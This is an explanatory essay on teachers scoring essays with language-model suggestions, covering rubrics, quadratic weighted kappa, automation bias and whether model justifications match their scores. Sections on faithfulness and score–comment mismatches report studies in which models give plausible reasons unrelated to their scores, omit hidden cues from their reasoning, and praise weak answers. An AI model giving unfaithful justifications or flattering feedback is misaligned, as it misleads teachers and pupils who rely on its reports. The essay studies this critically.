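# Essay scoring by teachers with language-model scores and justifications, and the risk of over-reliance

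## What collaborative essay scoring is and why the teacher stays in it

In collaborative essay scoring, a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) proposes a score for a student's essay and a teacher sets the final one. It is a form of automated essay scoring (AES), the use of computers to mark essays, which dates from the 1960s. Language models added a written justification, which the system presents as the reason for its score.

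A teacher opens a fifteen-year-old's essay on whether schools should ban phones. The screen shows a language model's proposed mark of 12 out of 20, with a short justification that the argument is clear but rests on a single example, the second half repeats the first, the tenses are inconsistent and the ending is abrupt. The teacher can accept the 12 with one click or enter a different mark, and has twenty-six more essays to score. Accepting saves several minutes and is right if the essay deserves about 12. If it deserves 15, the pupil loses three marks unless the teacher notices, and noticing requires the careful reading that the school hoped to shorten.

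The paragraph may not describe how the model arrived at the 12, even though it reads as if it does, because a model can generate sensible-sounding reasons that had little to do with the score. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely a justification reflects what determined the score.

In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a system much like this for English essays by Chinese high school students. They used 13,372 exam essays that experienced teachers had marked from 0 to 20, then had novice and expert markers score essays with the system's help. They knew of no earlier study that treated automated essay scoring as joint work between a marker and a model, so research on this exact arrangement is only a few years old.

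### Rubrics and the "correct" mark

The marker bases the 12 on a rubric, the written criteria and score levels for judging an essay. A rubric for the phone essay might allow 8 marks for content, 7 for language and 5 for structure. A marker who scores each criterion separately, which researchers call analytic scoring, could award 5, 4 and 3 and add them up. A marker who scores holistically would give a single mark of 12 for the whole essay.

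In *Can AI grade your essays?*, Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2024) describe holistic scoring as relying on implicit criteria that markers find hard to put into words. In their reading of earlier research, holistic and analytic scoring are about equally objective and mostly lead to similar judgements, although analytic scoring is more rigorous and less prone to errors. They add that there is little evidence on German school essays, which they study. Analytic scores help a teacher check a proposed score because they show mistakes that cancel out in a holistic one. A holistic 12, for example, can hide content marked two points too low and language marked two points too high.

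Trained markers also disagree with one another, whichever method they use, so Seßler and colleagues averaged several teachers' ratings to get the reference score, the score that a study treats as correct. They asked 37 teachers to rate 20 stories by pupils in Years 7 and 8 on ten criteria, from the headline to the spelling, each on a six-point scale. Every story got between three and seven ratings, 5.45 on average. Many data sets have fewer ratings per text. ASAP, the public collection of 12,978 essays that researchers most often use to test AES systems, has only two raters for most of its essays.

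Extra markers make the average score more precise. If teachers' marks for one essay have a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure), the mean of two independent markers has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the mean of five or six has one of about 0.9. Averaging does not remove biases that all the markers share, such as a preference for long essays. The "correct" score of 12 is therefore an estimate, and a study that counts a teacher's 13 as an error is partly measuring noise.

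### Quadratic weighted kappa

To compare a model's scores with reference scores, or one teacher's with another's, researchers could simply count identical marks. That would treat a miss of one point like a miss of eight, and it would reward luck: in a class where most essays deserve 12, a program that always prints 12 agrees with the teacher most of the time. The usual measure in AES research, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

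QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that the first marker scored i and the second scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each marker's scores were shuffled at random among the essays. K is the number of points on the scale, and the sums run over all pairs of scores. Agreement has weight zero, and a gap of four points has sixteen times the weight of a gap of one. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Negative values are possible.

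The factor (K − 1)² appears above and below the line and cancels, so the sum works with plain squared gaps. Five invented essays and three invented models are enough to try it:

| Essay | Reference score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 18 |
| QWK | | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

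Model A's squared gaps are 4, 0, 0, 0 and 4, which average 1.6. The chance term comes from pairing each of the five reference scores with each of Model A's five scores, which gives 25 squared gaps that add up to 280 and average 11.2. QWK is therefore 1 − 1.6/11.2 = 0.86. Model B is also off by four points in total, but all four are on essay 5. Its average squared gap is 3.2 against a chance value of 12.8, so its QWK is lower, at 0.75. A program that gave all five essays a 12 would score one of them exactly right but have a QWK of zero.

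Model C marks all five pupils two points too high and still reaches a QWK of 0.80. That is higher than Model B's QWK, although Model B gets only one pupil's mark wrong. A teacher can therefore learn something about a system's average quality from a QWK of 0.80, but not whether to trust the 12 on the screen.

### From counting features to writing reasons

The early AES programs measured statistical features of a text, such as word counts and sentence length, and converted them into a mark. With deep learning, researchers trained neural networks on essays that humans had already scored, and later built on BERT, a language model that turns text into numbers a classifier can use but does not write replies. According to Seßler and colleagues, systems up to 2022 still gave more weight to language than to content, and too little to coherence. With a large language model, a school supplies a rubric,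 the essay and an instruction in ordinary words, whereas the older systems needed a large stock of marked essays for training. At first, the large language models did not mark better. When Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the rubrics and sample essays from ASAP, its average QWK was 0.47, against about 0.79 for the two strongest BERT-based systems. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so that gap should not be taken to describe current models. The BERT-based systems were more accurate but gave only a number, so a teacher who doubted it had no reasons to examine, which helps explain the appeal of the newer systems.

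### What schools hope to gain, and why they keep a teacher

The first hope is that collaborative scoring will save teachers time. Seßler and colleagues calculate that a teacher of German with three classes of 25, four tests a year and a practice essay for each test must correct around 600 essays a year, more than two per working day.

It is less clear whether AI saves teachers much of that time. In Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), American teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. In a YouGov poll of British teachers in June 2026 for the trade show Bett, regular users most often put the saving at one or two hours, and 55 per cent of teachers who used AI worked the same hours as before (Kenney, *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*). In a more recent American survey, 64 per cent of users agreed that AI had freed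 time for the parts of the job that matter most to them (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). All these figures are teachers' own estimates and cover every use of AI, mostly lesson preparation. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser) reports that 35 per cent of English teachers who have never used AI expect no saving because someone has to check the output. That concern is reasonable for marking, where the time saved depends on how much of each essay the teacher still reads.

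Schools also hope for consistent scores. A model does not tire between the first essay and the twenty-seventh, but its scores can still vary when it scores the same essay again. Seßler and colleagues ran each of five models ten times on every essay, and the most consistent, OpenAI's o1, reached 0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical results. A model can also be consistently wrong, like Model C, and the models in their study tended to score too high.

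The simplest reason to keep a teacher in the process is that the model can score an essay wrongly. High school teachers told Xiao and colleagues in interviews that they had to review the essays even when the predicted scores were accurate, in case the model had made a mistake. High average accuracy does not remove the need for review, because nothing marks which scores are wrong.

Accountability is another reason to keep the teacher involved. If a parent disputes the 12, someone at the school has to defend it using the essay and the rubric. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on them. The public is wary of AI marking even with a teacher involved. In a YouGov poll of 2,221 adults reported by Tes, 62 per cent opposed teachers using AI to mark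 coursework and 27 per cent were in favour.

Teachers should also stay involved because they know their pupils. The models in the German study received the criteria, the text and the information that a 13-year-old had written it. A class teacher also knows what the class practised last month, which pupils are writing in their second language, and whether an essay sounds like the pupil who handed it in. How far this knowledge should affect a mark is debatable. It improves feedback, but in an exam that compares pupils it can just as easily bias the mark. This reason for involving the teacher is much stronger for classroom work than for anonymous exam scripts.

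### How many teachers use AI for marking

Most teachers who use AI do not mark with it. The National Education Union's *State of education* survey of members in English state schools found that in February 2026, 76 per cent of teachers used AI tools but only 7 per cent used them for marking. Among secondary teachers the figure was 10 per cent, up from 6 per cent a year earlier. In the Bett poll, 8 per cent of teachers who use AI used it for marking, or roughly 6 per cent of all teachers. The OECD's *Teaching for today's world* reports that about a third of lower secondary teachers across OECD countries had used AI in 2024, and that 26 per cent of those, or around 9 per cent of all lower secondary teachers, used it to assess or grade student work.

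American figures run higher. Gallup found that 16 per cent of public school teachers graded with AI at least once a month in spring 2025. The Statesboro Herald's *Survey finds mixed views on AI from Georgia teachers* reported that in a state audit in spring 2026, which drew 13,679 responses, 62 per cent said they never used AI for grading. Up to 38 per cent have therefore done so at some point, which can mean much less frequent use than Gallup's monthly measure requires. General use of AI by American teachers has levelled off at 62 per cent, one point above 2025, according to Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026).

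Wespieser reports that 46 per cent of teachers in England who used AI in late 2025 used it for marking, which does not fit the other evidence. The same article omits marking from its summary of common uses and concludes that teachers mostly use AI for other tasks, so the figure deserves little weight until another survey finds a similar one.

All these surveys cover marking or grading in general, so they include teachers who only have a chatbot check vocabulary quizzes, and they do not record who set the final mark. The share who score essays collaboratively is presumably smaller, and many of those teachers work without guidance. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, describes a Gallup survey from early 2026 in which 58 per cent of American public school teachers had received no guidance on AI for grading and feedback. Where there was guidance on grading,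 more than half of it neither encouraged nor discouraged the use of AI.

### Relying too much, relying too little

Suppose the reference score for the phone essay is 15 and the teacher accepts the proposed 12. This is over-reliance, which means accepting a model's suggestion when it is wrong. Now suppose 12 is right, but the teacher remembers a poor proposal from last week and raises the score to 15. This is under-reliance, or rejecting a correct suggestion and deciding wrongly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, notes that human-factors researchers have long used the terms misuse and disuse of automation, and that false alarms are a common cause of disuse.

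Some papers define over-reliance more broadly. The definition in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), used to sort reported incidents, also includes inattentive supervision and leaving a decision to AI alone. The narrow definition has the advantage that cases can be counted, provided there is a reference score and the gap from it is larger than ordinary disagreement between markers.

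Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary evidence too little. The justification for the score of 12 mentions "a single example". The teacher finds a second example in the fourth paragraph, decides that it probably does not count, and leaves the score unchanged. This is an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. There are also errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the last third of the essay came from a website and neither the score nor the justification hints at it, a teacher who reads only the passages the justification points to will miss the copying.

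Anchoring happens when a number someone has already seen pulls their later numerical judgement towards it. A colleague's pencilled score could have this effect as easily as a language model's, since anchoring does not depend on respect for machines. For example, a teacher who would have given an essay 16 unaided sees a suggested score of 12, disagrees, rereads the essay carefully and settles on 14. In a tally of accepted and rejected suggestions, this looks like independent judgement, even though the suggestion lowered the mark by two points.

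Collaborative scoring aims for complementary performance, in which the teacher and model together score more accurately than either does alone. If the teacher alone comes within a point of the reference score on 70 of 100 essays and the model alone does so on 75, together they must do so on more than 75. If they reached only 73, the model would have helped the teacher, but the teacher's changes would, on balance, have made the model's scores worse.

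Automation bias is well documented outside education. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, cites studies of aviation and monitoring tasks in which people using conventional automated systems overlooked problems the system had not flagged and acted on its wrong advice. It also cites similar evidence from AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, so a teacher whose first thirty proposals from the model all happened to be good may come to rely on it too much.

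The review also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected less. The two buttons beside the phone essay also differ in effort, since accepting the mark takes one click, while changing it takes a full reading and perhaps new reasons for the pupil. However, annotation is a simpler judgement than marking an essay, and teachers are trained and have to answer to the pupil for the mark. They may therefore be more careful than the annotators, but with 600 essays a year they may still not be careful enough.

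## How the model produces a score and a justification

The teacher marking the phone essay sees a 12 and a short paragraph. The system gets both by sending the language model a prompt, a long written instruction that contains the essay. In the GPT-4 version that Xiao and colleagues tried, the prompt gives the model the role of an impartial examiner and includes the rubric, the writing task, three sample essays with their scores and the essay to mark. To choose the samples for each new essay, the researchers converted every essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar texts, and picked the three marked essays nearest to the new one. This consistently worked better than drawing samples at random from different quality levels.

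The prompt also requires GPT-4 to point to specific elements of the essay for each criterion, list and count the language errors, and only then award marks. The Chinese college entrance rubric bases the language mark on the number of errors: up to two earn the full 8 points, seven or eight earn 5, and more than twelve earn at most 2. The model returns an explanation and a score for each of content, language and structure, followed by a total. Some systems also return the passages they used as evidence, so that the interface can highlight them in the essay.

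A language model writes the score and justification one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a number. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, using the prompt and what it has written so far. When it reaches the total, it might give 12 a probability of 0.4, 13 a probability of 0.3 and 11 a probability of 0.2 (invented figures), then output 12. This procedure does not require the model to add up its marks or make the total consistent with the paragraph it has just written.

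### Reasons before the score, or after it

Whether the justification could have affected the score depends first of all on the order in which the model writes them. Let E stand for the essay and the rest of the prompt, r for the reasons and s for the score. The probability of a complete answer then splits up as follows:

Reasons first: P(r, s | E) = P(r | E) × P(s | r, E)

Score first: P(s, r | E) = P(s | E) × P(r | s, E)

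When the model gives the score first, it generates the 12 before any of the justification, so the term for the score, P(s | E), does not contain r. When it gives the reasons first, the score is conditioned on both r and E, so the remark about the single example may have lowered the mark. The remark may also have had no effect, because the model still has the whole essay in its prompt and can arrive at 12 whatever it wrote in between.

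In all of Xiao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 wrote its reasons before its score, an approach called chain-of-thought prompting, but this did not make it good at applying a rubric. On the ASAP essays, adding a rubric raised its average QWK only from 0.33 to 0.34, and adding sample essays as well raised it to 0.47. The rubric helped more on the Chinese exam essays, where QWK was 0.47 without it, 0.53 with it, and 0.67 with sample essays too.

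Do, Ryu and Lee (2025), in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, deliberately put the score before the justification. They wanted a small model that could justify its scores, but the ASAP essays come with scores and no justifications. So they had a large model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), write them. They gave it each essay with the scores from human markers and asked for one sentence explaining each score. They then trained the small model, about a ninetieth of the size, to output a score followed by such a sentence.

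The markers gave one of these essays, a short piece about patience, 4 out of 6 for conventions. The large model justified the 4 by saying that the essay showed some control over grammar and spelling but had errors such as "Being patience" and "Me and my group". It could have cited the same two errors if the markers had given a 3. The small model therefore learns what a believable reason for a mark looks like from a model that had no part in choosing the mark.

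Developers work this way because it produces better text. *FeedEval* (2026) compared feedback from a language model that was given the human score, the rubric, or both. An automatic evaluator rated the feedback written with both as the most valid for 64 per cent of essays, and the feedback written with the rubric alone as the most valid for only 9 per cent.

Do and colleagues' small model also scored more accurately than the same model trained without reasons, which averaged a QWK of 0.66 across the criteria, and than the strongest earlier system in their comparison, at 0.71. Both the scores and the reasons were better when the model wrote the score first. The authors argue that the training steers the model towards scores it can justify. That is a plausible account of what the model learns, but it does not mean that the justification given for a particular essay caused that essay's score.

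### A separate classifier for the score

Xiao and colleagues also had too few written explanations for the scores, so they gave GPT-4 a template and a few explanations curated by experts, and had it write the rest to go with the existing scores. They then fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by continuing its training on the essays, scores and explanations. The fine-tuned model takes the rubric, the task and an essay, and writes several comments, a level and a mark for each criterion. Xiao and colleagues call it the slow module, after the distinction in psychology between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

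The fast module is much simpler and produces a score without writing any text. LLaMA3 first turns the essay into an embedding. A single added layer, called a classifier, then multiplies the numbers in the embedding by learned weights, converts the results into a probability for each possible score, and picks a score. The researchers trained this layer after the slow module, using the fine-tuned model's embeddings and the teachers' scores. In use, the fast module scores every essay, and the slow module runs only when the fast module's confidence score is low or when someone wants an explanation. Scoring took 0.2 hours of computing with the fast module and about 10 hours with the slow one.

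The table gives the QWK of each version in 2024, with a plain BERT classifier for comparison.

| Version | ASAP, average of eight essay sets | Chinese exam essays, overall score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B fine-tuned on scores only | 0.6617 | 0.7544 |
| Slow module (scores and reasons) | 0.5691 | 0.7310 |
| Fast module (scores only) | 0.7151 | 0.7364 |
| Both modules combined | 0.7162 | 0.7634 |
| BERT classifier (scores only) | 0.6725 | 0.7674 |

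Training LLaMA3 to explain as well as score lowered its performance on ASAP by 0.09. Xiao and colleagues suspect this happened because the training treats the digits of a score like any other text. If a training answer has 200 tokens and four of them are marks, the marks make up only 2 per cent of what the model learns to reproduce. Writing 12 where the teacher gave 15 may then count for no more than choosing a wrong adjective. Surprisingly, Do and colleagues' model became more accurate after the same kind of training. Its reasons were one sentence long and came after the mark, whereas the comments in Xiao and colleagues' sample output come before it. Order and length may explain the difference, but the models also differ, and no experiment has separated these possible causes.

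On ASAP, the two modules combined score only 0.001 higher than the fast module alone, with small gains on six essay sets and losses on the other two. On the Chinese essays the gain is larger, at 0.027, but the BERT classifier does just as well there without a generative language model. The argument for this system therefore depends mostly on its explanations. Crowdworkers compared 20 pairs of explanations, one from the system and one from GPT-4. They preferred the system's in 35 per cent of pairs and GPT-4's in 25 per cent, and called the rest a tie. This test is small, and it measures how good the explanations look to a reader, not how faithfully they describe the scoring.

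The reasons on the screen can come from a different process than the score. For a typical essay, the fast module supplies the 12, and the slow module supplies the paragraph and its own mark, which might be 14. Both use the same fine-tuned LLaMA3, so they will often agree, but the remark about the abrupt ending could not have influenced the 12. When an essay has a low confidence score, the slow module's mark replaces the fast module's, so the score and reasons come from the same piece of writing. Markers in the co-grading experiment worked with scores and reasons from this system.

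LLaMA3-8B is an old model, and newer designs divide the scoring work differently. In *Rank-Then-Score* (2025), a fine-tuned model compares the essay with each of two reference essays, in both orders so that position does not decide the result. A second model then receives the essay and a set of candidate scores and outputs only a number. *LCES* (2025) also has the model compare essays in pairs, but has it briefly justify each verdict. Such a justification explains why one essay is better than another, not why it deserves a score of 12.

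Other recent systems also give a comment with every mark. *MAGIC* (2025) divides the criteria among several copies of a model, known as agents. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports that language-model scores for graduate students' academic English were typically within one point of human scores on a ten-point scale, and that the accompanying comments identified more writing problems than the human assessors' comments did. The comments give the teacher more to read, but they do not establish how the model arrived at each mark.

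### Extracting the evidence first

Another way to tie the reasons to the score is to collect the evidence before scoring. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) splits the job between two agents. An extraction agent reads the answer and fills in a fixed form with one entry for each rubric requirement. A scoring agent then assigns the score using the form, the rubric and the original answer.

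The main example is a short science answer about which plastic stretches most. The rubric gives 3 points for a valid conclusion and two improvements to the experiment, and 2 points for a conclusion and one improvement. The pupil concluded that sample B stretched most and proposed two improvements, stating the kind of plastic and stating how much weight hangs on each clamp. The extraction agent entered only the conclusion and the weight in the form, and the scoring agent gave 2 points. A teacher who checks the form can see that the kind of plastic is missing and decide whether it should have counted. This omission would be much harder to spot from a general comment such as "good conclusion, but the improvements need more detail".

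The extra step of extracting components raised QWK on essays, but from a low base. The test used one ASAP set, with essays of about 350 words and five components to extract. With GPT-4o, QWK rose from 0.25 to 0.34, although the share of exactly matching scores fell slightly, from 28 to 27 per cent. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, QWK rose from 0.43 to 0.58 and exact matches from 34 to 49 per cent. The best trained BERT-based systems in Xiao and colleagues' comparison exceeded 0.8 on the same essay set, though on a different score scale. Results on short answers were mixed, and the extra step made the 70-billion-parameter model worse on a biology question that only required counting key points.

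The form can contain errors. Two annotators checked 258 short science answers and found that the agent had correctly counted the improvements to the experimental design in 72 per cent of them. Wang, Ding and colleagues did not repeat this check on essays, where "a clear line of argument" is presumably harder to extract than a proposed change to an experiment.

The form also does not bind the scoring agent, which has the complete answer and instructions to use it to correct mistakes in the form. The agent can therefore give a mark that the form does not support. *Ratas framework* (2025) avoids this problem by having the model decide only whether each of the smallest rules in the rubric is met, as a 1 or a 0, with a reason for each. The program calculates the total from these decisions. A teacher can then check the arithmetic but still cannot see why the model judged a particular rule unmet.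 The method also needs a rubric that breaks down into yes-or-no rules, which works better for exam answers than for style or originality.

### Testing whether the reasons are faithful

Researchers cannot tell whether a justification is faithful by reading it. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, measured how similar the models' reasons are to those of human markers. Such comparisons can help find the source of a scoring disagreement, but a model could write exactly what an experienced teacher would write and still have scored the essay by its length. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing or removing something and checking whether the score changes.

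*Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026), a student workshop paper from a large conference on language technology, applied this idea to human markers. Ten expert tutors had marked 100 secondary school stories out of 40, using ten criteria, and produced 400 records containing their marks, comments and highlighted passages. The paper used a formula to reconstruct each score from the marks and highlights, then recalculated it after deleting parts of the record. Deleting a central criterion, such as description or characters, lowered the reconstructed score by about 25 per cent, while deleting highlighted passages hardly changed it. The paper concludes that the score depends on the criteria, and that the passages may serve mainly to justify it afterwards.

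The formula produces much of this contrast. For each criterion, it takes the mark as a fraction of the maximum, assigns that fraction to every highlighted passage and averages over the passages. If the phone essay had 5 out of 8 for content and three highlighted passages, the average would be (0.625 + 0.625 + 0.625) / 3 = 0.625, and it would stay at 0.625 until the last passage was deleted. The paper also identifies the central criteria by deleting them one at a time, then confirms the choice by deleting them again. It acknowledges that the test concerns the structure of the explanations and cannot show what caused the tutors' scores.

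In the same records, the numbers of highlighted passages under the ten criteria together explained only 16 per cent of the variation in total scores. One tutor highlighted four passages about characters in a story that earned a third of the marks for characters, and one passage about theme in another story that earned full marks for theme. A large number of highlighted passages therefore does not show that a score is well supported. Talsania and colleagues also cite older psychological research in which people often could not report what had driven their judgements. Teachers' justifications may not give the real reasons for their scores either, which makes them an imperfect standard for judging a model's justifications.

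Models have one advantage as test subjects, which is that a researcher can alter an essay and have the same model score it afresh. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, did this with essays by learners of English. They made eight kinds of change, such as misspelling words, simplifying the vocabulary or shuffling the sentences, and tried to keep everything else the same. For N essays, the effect of a change is the average difference it makes:

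Effect = (1/N) × Σ (score of altered essay − score of original essay)

BERT-type models responded to errors and to simpler or more complex language, but had trouble detecting disrupted essay structure. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 responded to all three, even though their scores agreed less well with human scores. A model can therefore have a higher QWK but follow the rubric less closely. A manual comparison of the feedback on original and altered essays also found that the language models' comments reflected the changes.

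This is the best evidence for the justifications, and it comes from real essays. However, it shows that the score and comment respond to the same features, not that one depends on the other. If someone shuffled the phone essay, the fast module could lower the mark and the slow module could produce a comment about poor structure, each without any input from the other.

A stricter test is to delete the sentences that a model's justification names as decisive, which should change the score more than deleting other sentences does. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) ran deletion tests of this kind on ratings of teaching, using lesson transcripts rather than essays. It compared the sentences that language models ranked as important with those picked out by SHAP, a statistical method that assigns each part of a text a share of the prediction. The paper describes this as the first systematic comparison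 of its kind for educational uses.

A justification can also be unfaithful because it omits something that influenced the score. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which hidden cues influenced a model's answers but did not appear in its written reasoning. More recent reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced them. These experiments used questions with definite answers. In essay scoring, the essay's length or an unusual name in it could act as such a cue. Having the model write its reasons before the score would not prevent this, because it could still leave the cue out.

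Asking a model how it scores does not solve the problem either, because the rubric it writes is another justification that may not be faithful. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2025) had models write down the rubrics they used for pupils' science answers. These differed noticeably from the human rubrics, and the models often took shortcuts instead of following the reasoning that human markers expect. Giving the models a good analytic rubric narrowed the gap and improved their scoring.

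Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, bypassed the models' own accounts and intervened in their calculations. They studied 25 open models scoring 75 answers from a Taiwanese university English test, ranging from short replies to essays of about 200 words. While a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations. The authors took good answers, had another model damage one criterion at a time, and subtracted the average activations:

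Grammar direction = average for good answers − average for the same answers with damaged grammar

Adding this difference to the activations while the model scored an answer with bad grammar raised the score, as expected. But across all the criteria, the matching direction raised the score by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, on scales with a maximum of 5 or 6, which is less than 2 per cent of the effect. If the model assessed grammar separately, adding the vocabulary direction to an answer with bad grammar should help much less than adding the grammar direction. The models could partly tell the criteria apart in the longer tasks, but the score behaved as though most of the directions changed the same overall judgement of quality. A justification that attributes a lost mark to grammar and not to vocabulary would then draw a distinction that had almost no effect on the score.

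These were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and none had much more than 10 billion parameters. Their scores agreed poorly with human ones, with a median correlation of 0.41, although the seven best models showed the same pattern. Huang and colleagues did not examine any written reasons. They also point out that human markers let an overall impression influence their marks for single criteria, which is known as the halo effect, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. A current commercial model may work differently, but its list of sub-scores is not evidence that it does.

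Evidence on commercial models comes from shorter answers. Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Score Accuracy*, analysed 3,041 answers by computer science students, averaging about 540 characters, that three such models had scored on several criteria. The sub-scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.99. When two sub-scores correlate at 0.99, a teacher who has seen one learns almost nothing from the other. The instructors gave only overall grades, so it is unclear how closely human sub-scores for these answers would have correlated.

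### When the comment and the mark disagree

Teachers can sometimes see without an experiment that a score does not match its justification. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, followed 19 teachers in Washington state who tried an AI grading platform in subjects from English to engineering. A marine biology teacher found the comments fairly accurate but "inconsistent in terms of how it attached numbers to that feedback". The tool had scored some of this teacher's students out of 20 and others out of 10 on a 10-point test. In an engineering class, it deducted points for things not in the rubric. An English teacher reported that students asked whether their grades were right, because the feedback was so positive and the scores so low.

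This was a small pilot with volunteers, and about half of the assessments consisted of short answers, so it does not show how often such mismatches occur in essays. The mismatch that puzzled the English students probably arose because models praise nearly everything. On the weakest short answers in Zhao and colleagues' study, which the instructor graded 0 to 2 out of 10, 47 to 57 per cent of the models' comments contained praise, compared with 23 per cent of the instructor's. On an automatic measure of tone from −1 to +1, the instructor's comments on these answers scored −0.07 and the models' scored between +0.17 and +0.26. The instructor's tone became steadily more positive as the grade rose, while the models' hardly changed.

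The models' comments also pointed out misconceptions less often. For the same weak answers, 31.5 per cent of the instructor's comments identified one, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of the models' comments, which mostly listed missing content and suggested improvements. These categories were detected by searching for typical words, which is crude, but the differences are large. If essay comments follow the same pattern, a friendly paragraph beside the phone essay gives little evidence of whether 12 is too low, because the paragraph might have been much the same beside an 8.

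A teacher can most easily catch a mismatch between the score and the justification when the rubric includes something to count. Under the Chinese rubric, for example, nine language errors earn 4 points out of 8, so if the justification lists nine errors and the language mark is 7, the list or the mark must be wrong. Most criteria can't be checked this way. The comment "The argument is clear but rests on a single example" fits a 10 as well as a 14, so the score can be off by several marks while the comment still looks right.

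## The scoring errors a teacher has to catch

How far the teacher can rely on the 12 depends on the model, the prompt and the school. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, gave 761 psychology assignments from three British universities to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They tried 27 prompts per model on a fifth of the assignments, then tested each model's most accurate prompt on the other 608. GPT-5.4 reached a QWK of 0.61 at Cambridge, the best of the three, but with the same prompt it reached 0.28 at Manchester Metropolitan University, the worst of the three.

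The wider spread of marks at Manchester accounts for only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Manchester and Cambridge, even though the models do badly on very high and very low marks. Among assignments that human markers gave marks in the 60s, the models' combined mark was off by 5.4 points at Manchester and 2.4 at Cambridge. The cause could be the assignments, the students' writing or the human marks. Each assignment had a single final mark, so nobody can tell how noisy the marks were at each university.

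### Current accuracy on essays

The prompt also affects accuracy, in ways that are hard to predict. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points out of 100 across the 27 prompts, while GPT-5.4's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. Giving the models the university's full rubric made Gemini's marks less accurate by 1.3 points on average and made almost no difference for the other two models.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found more mixed results for rubrics. They tested five open models, without sample essays, on three public essay collections. ASAP 2.0 has one overall score for each essay by American pupils, while ELLIPSE and DREsS have separate scores for several criteria on essays by learners of English. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, did better on ASAP 2.0 with the full rubric, but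 better on the other two collections when the prompt just named the criteria and the scale. The version with 405 billion parameters was less accurate on all three, so a larger model is not always a safer choice.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, has the widest comparison of models. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays from ASAP.

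| Study | Essays | Model and prompt | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | Psychology assignments: Cambridge / Nottingham / Manchester | GPT-5.4, short grade descriptions, usual spread of grades, criterion by criterion | 0.61 / 0.35 / 0.28 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.6, no rubric, usual spread of grades, grade band first | 0.49 / 0.41 / 0.33 |
| | | Gemini 3 Flash, no rubric, usual spread of grades, criterion by criterion | 0.48 / 0.38 / 0.32 |
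| Kucia and colleagues | ASAP 2.0 (24,728 essays) | Llama 3.1 70B, full rubric / scale only | 0.60 / 0.53 |
| | ELLIPSE (6,482 essays) | Llama 3.1 70B, full rubric / criterion names only | 0.24 / 0.32 |
| | DREsS (8,487 essays) | Llama 3.1 70B, full rubric / criterion names only | 0.39 / 0.41 |
| Sunkavalli | ENEM practice essays (977) | Twelve models, official five-criterion rubric | 0.18 to 0.38 |

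These figures are lower than the best ones for Xiao and colleagues' system, which was trained on marked essays of the same kind. Most teachers who paste an essay into a chatbot are using a model without such training.

Human markers also disagree with each other, so a model's agreement with one marker should be compared with a second marker's. On the four ASAP sets, the best model's scores correlated with one trained marker's at 0.51 to 0.69, while a second trained marker's scores correlated with the first's at 0.62 to 0.77. The best model's typical error was smaller than the second marker's on one set and larger on three. Corsi and colleagues had no second set of marks, so they compared their results with older studies, in which pairs of human markers correlated at 0.47 to 0.93. The best model at Cambridge was within that range at 0.67, but the best models at the other two universities were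 slightly below it, at 0.46 and 0.43.

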